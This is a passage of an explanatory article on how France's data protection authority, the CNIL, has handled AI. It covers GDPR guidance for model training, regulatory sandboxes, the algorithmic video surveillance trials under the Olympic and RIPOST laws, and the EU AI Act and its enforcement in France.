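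In *AI system development*, the CNIL rejects the idea that the GDPR prevents AI innovation in Europe. It acknowledges that developers find the law difficult to apply, especially when training models, but maintains that they must address the risks to the people whose data they use.

Louis Dutheillet de la Mothe, the CNIL's secretary general, explained the approach to Paris councillors on 27 September 2024, around the time Pailhès left. Developers kept telling the CNIL that they did not know whether their work was legal. Some feared that a bank would cut off their funding if somebody later declared it illegal. According to Ville de Paris' *Auditions d'acteurs du secteur de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2024), the CNIL therefore offered to consider developers compliant if they followed its instructions, and to warn them if it had to change those instructions.

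The CNIL was publishing before the European authorities had agreed on their position, and he said openly that he expected them or the courts to contradict it on some points. But waiting would have prolonged companies' arguments with their own lawyers.

The bargain is most useful to a company that operates only in France, because the CNIL's positions don't bind courts or other countries' data protection authorities. In 2025, the law firm Hogan Lovells praised the CNIL's practical approach but also saw a divergence within the EU that European institutions and regulators would have to resolve.

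Civil liberties groups have challenged the legal basis for training AI on personal data. In June 2024 noyb, the privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, complained to eleven national authorities, including the CNIL, about Meta's plan to train AI on Facebook and Instagram posts. It argued that Meta should ask users for permission, because an opt-out puts the work on them and may come too late once a model has learned from their posts.

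That complaint was about Meta, but it also applies to much of what the CNIL's guidance allows. The CNIL generally holds that developers don't always need consent, because legitimate interest can be enough if the safeguards are strong. It considers consent often impractical for data collected from the web.

This is a sensible reading of the GDPR, which puts consent and legitimate interest on an equal footing. But the critics are right that, in practice, people can object only if they know a developer has their data, and hardly anyone will read a general notice on the website of a company they have never dealt with. This is also a problem for Pailhès's 2019 argument. He expected people to share more once they felt protected, but a developer can follow the CNIL's rules while most people in its training data are unaware of those rules.

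### The sandboxes

The CNIL also tested its approach on individual projects. It launched its first sandbox in 2021, when Pailhès was in charge of technology and innovation. Participants get time with the CNIL's lawyers and engineers, but the programme does not relax any rules, unlike the sandboxes Villani had proposed. The CNIL has no general power to suspend an EU regulation.

Dutheillet de la Mothe told the Paris councillors that the CNIL usually issued two calls for projects a year. One is for the sandbox, which has a different theme each time. The other is for "enhanced support", which lasts six months and is open to projects outside that theme. A project has to be fairly advanced, and its owner has to assign enough people to it. The CNIL and the project owner list the legal and technical problems and meet every two weeks or once a month to work through them. Ville de Paris recorded that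 the CNIL can take only a handful of applicants because the work uses so much staff time.

The first edition, on health, supported 12 projects. The second, in 2022, supported 10 in education, where the data often concern children. For the third, on AI in public services, the CNIL selected four projects and gave some help to four others. The four selected projects included a tool from the employment agency France Travail to help its advisers suggest training, and a project by the Nantes metropolitan authority on water consumption.

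Nantes wanted to use AI to help residents understand their water use. A household's water readings can show when people are at home or away. The authority needed the readings for billing, so it had to establish whether it could also use them to analyse behaviour. It could not rely on legitimate interest as its legal basis, because the GDPR does not let public authorities do so for their official tasks. A public body in this position would normally rely on its public service mission and show that the analysis serves it.

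Dutheillet de la Mothe used water data to illustrate what can go wrong. If someone trains an AI system on a database that includes names, a user who asks about a particular woman may get her water consumption, address and meter number. The CNIL's general guidance suggests a fairly simple precaution, removing names and addresses before training and keeping only the details the analysis needs. Encryption and access restrictions can protect the original records.

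He argued for dealing with this early by citing Linky, the meter that Piednoir had raised with Pailhès five years before. The CNIL had considered the meters legitimate but thought the operators had not configured the system properly for the risks, and it ordered changes after the public had already reacted badly. Nantes could raise its questions while it was still designing its project. According to its *Artificial intelligence* news page, the CNIL published its recommendations to all the public service projects on 18 April 2025 so that other administrations could use them.

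## 2022–2026: Olympic cameras and the EU AI Act

Nantes already had a lawful reason to read the meters, so it could work out its water project with the CNIL. Police and town halls that wanted software to analyse camera footage of people in the street usually had no lawful basis for it, and from 2022 the CNIL had to say what the law should allow. Pailhès, still the CNIL's director of technology, doesn't seem to have spoken publicly about the cameras.

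### Situations and faces

A city may have hundreds of cameras and only a few people watching the screens. Algorithmic video surveillance is software that checks all the images and alerts an operator when it detects something, such as a fire or a person on the ground. The CNIL calls cameras with this software "augmented".

Facial recognition, by contrast, measures a face and compares it with stored faces to identify someone. The law scholar Winston Maxwell (2021) explained the difference with software that checks whether people are wearing masks. He compared it to telling a cat from a dog, since the software sorts heads into two groups without needing to know whose they are. But he warned that people could turn such systems into tools of general surveillance, and he thought this risk explained the CNIL's extreme caution.

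The law makes a similar distinction. Under the GDPR, data about someone's body or behaviour are biometric when the aim is to identify that person uniquely. Software that only counts passengers doesn't identify them individually.

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, considers the distinction misleading and calls the whole technology biometric surveillance. It told the CNIL in March 2022 that it had been documenting these systems for three years. Its *S'opposer à la vidéosurveillance automatisée* (2022) reports that Marseille wanted to detect "abnormal" behaviour and that Roubaix had bought software that can follow a person. The absence of facial recognition is a real safeguard, but it doesn't settle whether a system is acceptable, because following someone from camera to camera by their clothes can be very intrusive even if the police never learn their name.

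### The CNIL's position in 2022

The CNIL published its position in July 2022, after a public consultation. Without asking for a ban, it held that the most intrusive uses needed a specific law. These include most uses by police and other public authorities to detect offences. For example, a town may not add software to its street cameras to catch people dumping rubbish, according to the CNIL's *Synthèse des références juridiques applicables* (2024).

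The GDPR also often gives people the right to object to an organisation's use of their data. An organisation using augmented cameras can't honour such an objection, because the cameras film everyone who walks past and would have to recognise the objectors in order to ignore them. Using these cameras therefore usually requires a legal text that sets the right aside and explains why.

The CNIL was more permissive about statistical uses. A metro operator can count passengers and show travellers which trains are least crowded, provided that the results are anonymous and nobody uses them to intervene on the spot. ActuIA's *La CNIL publie sa position sur le déploiement des caméras augmentées* reported that the CNIL wanted public authorities to limit other uses to the most legitimate cases, because too many augmented cameras would change people's relationship with public space.

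The CNIL in effect gave La Quadrature du Net the same reply. The regulator shared the group's fear that the cameras would spread, but thought parliament should decide after a democratic debate. That is a reasonable view of a regulator's job, though it gives little protection if parliament wants the cameras.

### The Olympic law

On 22 December 2022, the government presented a bill for the 2024 Paris Olympics that included a trial of augmented cameras. The CNIL had given its opinion on 8 December. It called the use of these cameras a turning point, but found that the main safeguards matched its July recommendations. Vie publique's *Sécurité des JO 2024 de Paris* (2023) reported that the CNIL still saw several major privacy issues in the bill as a whole.

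Five associations in the Observatoire des libertés et du numérique (OLN), a civil liberties coalition, then took their objections to the Constitutional Council. OLN (2023) opposed both the cameras and the body scanners that the bill allowed. The Council's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) upheld the camera article, with reservations. One requires the prefect, the state's representative in each department, to end an authorisation as soon as the reasons for it no longer hold.

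The law took effect that month and allowed the trial until 31 March 2025. Although people associate it with the Olympics, it covered any sporting, recreational or cultural event that was particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. The police, the fire services and the security staff of the SNCF and RATP, which run trains and the Paris metro, could use the software at the venue, nearby and on the transport serving it. A decree limited them to eight kinds of event:

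- abandoned objects;
- weapons;
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way;
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area;
- a person on the ground;
- a crowd movement;
- excessive crowd density;
- a fire breaking out.

The law banned facial recognition, other biometric processing and automatic links with other databases. An alert could only draw an operator's attention, so the police could not prosecute anyone based on an alert alone. Operators had to record how they responded to each alert. The prefect had to authorise each use for a limited time and place, and the public normally had to be told.

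The CNIL also gave the software's suppliers tailored support, as its president described in *Audition devant la Commission des lois de l'Assemblée nationale* (Denis, 2023).

### What the evaluation found

An independent committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux, a senior member of the Conseil d'État, evaluated the trial and reported in early 2025. It found that results varied widely with the operator, the camera's position and, above all, what the software was meant to detect.

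The software detected people in forbidden areas and movement in the wrong direction fairly well. These are simple to define, because an operator can draw a line on the image and set an alert for when someone crosses it. It measured crowd density less reliably, since people in a packed crowd hide one another. It was poor at finding abandoned objects, which it could confuse with street furniture, and also had difficulty detecting fires, people on the ground and crowd movements.

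This is awkward for the law's supporters, because an abandoned bag or a stampede is much closer to the dangers they had in mind than someone walking the wrong way down a corridor. Denis had warned deputies in September 2023 that a detection system would make more errors on cameras with poor resolution. Better cameras might therefore fix some of the failures, but others are harder to fix because the software can't distinguish a forgotten bag from one that someone has merely put down.

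Supporters blamed the timetable. According to the Assemblée nationale, the rapporteur for the security part of the next Olympic bill told deputies that everyone involved thought the preparation time had been too short and wanted to continue the trial to learn what the technology could do. This argument has some merit, as operators had less than a year between the decree and the Games. But it supports another trial with another evaluation, and only the trial is certain. After parliament extended the trial again in 2026, La Quadrature du Net noted that nobody knew whether the evaluation committee would continue.

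### From the Paris Games to 2030

Parliament first tried to extend the trial through a bill on transport security. On 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it had no direct or indirect link to the original bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a later case. Because the ruling was procedural, parliament was free to try again.

The bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics extended the camera trial to 2027. The Assemblée nationale's rapporteur acknowledged that the trial would end before the 2030 Games, but argued that an experiment should not go on forever.

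In the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025), one deputy argued that private companies designed the algorithms without real public control, and that some towns were already using them illegally. The Defender of Rights, an independent official who handles complaints against public bodies, had told the evaluation committee that in practice people could not challenge a prefect's order in court in time. In an amendment on the Assemblée nationale's site, left-wing deputies proposed publishing each order a month in advance. This seems a modest request for a concert or football match, since the organisers know the date long before.

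Within months, the RIPOST law, a broad law on public order, expanded the trial again. It extended the trial to 2030, and the Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August 2026, as RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reported. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), the law also lets the authorities use the software around buildings and public places particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, even when no event is taking place. An authorisation can last three months, and the prefect can renew it for as long as the threat lasts.

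La Quadrature du Net concluded that surveillance could become almost permanent. The law's wording supports this, since it covers places that are "permanently" exposed and sets no limit on renewals. The group also objected that officials interpret the risk too broadly, citing the software's use at Taylor Swift's concerts. That example is weaker than it looks, because organisers cancelled her Vienna concerts in August 2024 over a terrorist plot.

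Some attempts to widen the use of these cameras failed. Paul Midy, a deputy from Macron's party, proposed an amendment to the RIPOST law to legalise software that looks for signs of theft in shops, which the Conseil d'État and the CNIL had both found illegal. Negotiators from the two houses dropped the amendment, though La Quadrature du Net says many shops use the software anyway. The Conseil d'État also sided with the CNIL against the city of Nice over its algorithmic cameras. The lawyer Vincent Fauchoux reads that ruling as preventing local authorities from using such systems until parliament provides a specific legal framework.

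The CNIL's demand for a law has therefore held up in court. It has made towns and shops wait, but it has not kept the police trial small or short.

### Pailhès's balance and the AI Act

In 2019, before there was a draft EU regulation on AI, Pailhès told parliament that legislators would have to balance a European standard against competitiveness. He was not arguing against regulation. His slides, in the Assemblée nationale's record, listed rules for checking and certifying algorithms among four priorities on which France wanted to agree with the EU. Villani ended the same hearing by citing the Chinese AI specialist Kai-Fu Lee, who was telling audiences around the world that regulation and slow consultation would leave Europe unable to compete.

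The European Commission had promised a law within its first hundred days, but took until April 2021 to propose one. The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. The CNIL's *Entry into force of the European AI Regulation* (2024) describes four levels of risk:

- The Act bans a few practices outright, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work.
- High-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, need risk management, technical documentation and an assessment before sale.
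- Chatbots and systems that generate content have to meet transparency rules.
- Most other systems have no specific obligations.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules because they have too many uses to fit into one risk level. Their developers must document them and, for the most powerful models, also assess large-scale risks, such as use in cyberattacks.

The Act also bans the police from using facial recognition to identify people in public in real time, with narrow exceptions. France's augmented cameras fall outside this ban as long as they don't identify anyone, so EU law also treats detecting situations differently from recognising faces.

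### Two laws for the same system

The GDPR covers any use of personal data, while the AI Act covers AI systems and models. The CNIL gives an example of each possible combination:

| System | AI Act duties | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Managing a power plant | Yes | No |
| Guessing people's interests for advertising | No | Yes |
| Sorting CVs | Yes | Yes |
| Simulation in a video game | No | No |

When a company buys software that ranks job applicants, the AI Act requires the developer to test and document it, while the GDPR requires the employer to have a legal ground for using the applicants' data and to tell them about it. The employer can use the developer's documentation to assess privacy risks for GDPR purposes. In exceptional cases, the AI Act also lets developers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias, which the GDPR makes difficult.

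This overlap was the main reason for making the CNIL an AI supervisor. The Conseil d'État's August 2022 study of AI in public services recommended that the CNIL take on the job after a thorough reorganisation. Denis used the study in her September 2023 statement to deputies, arguing that regulating AI and regulating personal data were so closely connected that the CNIL should have an important role. She also said the CNIL would need more staff.

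Denis described how the CNIL would inspect a chatbot. Its staff would look first at the application, to see what happens to the text people type, then at the training data, and finally at the model itself, which she called the hardest part. To correct a fact, developers would have to add something that corrects the model's answers rather than retrain it.

The CNIL already had relevant experience. In October 2022 it fined the American company Clearview AI 20 million euros for building a facial recognition database from photographs on the web, a practice that the AI Act later banned. But much of the Act resembles product safety law and covers AI in products such as toys and lifts, which a privacy regulator has no special knowledge of. Denis was also asking for more power and money for her own institution, as most regulators would.

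### The government and the CNIL during the negotiations

The government and the CNIL weighed the two sides of Pailhès's balance differently. In June 2021 the European data protection authorities, including the CNIL, called for a general ban on automated recognition of people's faces and other features in public spaces. The French government wanted more leeway for the police and security services, and the position EU governments adopted in December 2022 widened the exceptions.

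They also differed over general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, without penalties at first. The French company Mistral AI had just begun to compete with American developers, and the French government feared that strict rules would hold it back. Macron complained the next month that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce or invent.

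Two months earlier, Denis had mentioned the European Parliament's plan for stricter rules on these models without endorsing or opposing it. She argued that the CNIL could not wait for the new law, because the GDPR already applied and the law would not take effect before 2025. The final Act kept binding rules for general-purpose models but applied the strictest ones only to the most powerful models. There is no evidence that Pailhès, by then at the CNIL, influenced either side.

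### Who enforces the Act in France

Each country had until 2 August 2025 to name its authorities. France missed the deadline and in September published a plan that needed legislation to take effect. The plan divided the work among existing regulators. The consumer protection directorate, DGCCRF, would coordinate them and deal with the Commission. The banking supervisor would check AI used for credit and insurance, and the media regulator Arcom would help police AI-generated images and text.

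Under the plan, the CNIL would supervise areas close to its existing work, including biometrics and AI used by the police. This is in line with the Act, which gives data protection authorities a special role in supervising such systems. The CNIL's role would be substantial, but smaller than the Conseil d'État had recommended.

General-purpose models are mostly outside the national plan. The Commission's AI Office supervises them, though the CNIL can still apply the GDPR to French developers. Mistral, for example, answers to the AI Office for its documentation and to the CNIL for the personal data in its training set.

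The division makes agreement between regulators more important. In June 2026 Nacera Bekhat, the CNIL's head of economic affairs, called guidance on the overlap between the GDPR and the AI Act a priority (Figueiredo, 2026, *GDPR-AI Act interplay is key priority for French digital regulator*). She warned that companies would face an unnecessary burden if they handled the two laws separately.

The AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but the technical standards for compliance were late. The EU has postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and medical devices. Until the rules apply, someone rejected by CV-sorting software in France has to rely mainly on the GDPR and ordinary discrimination law.
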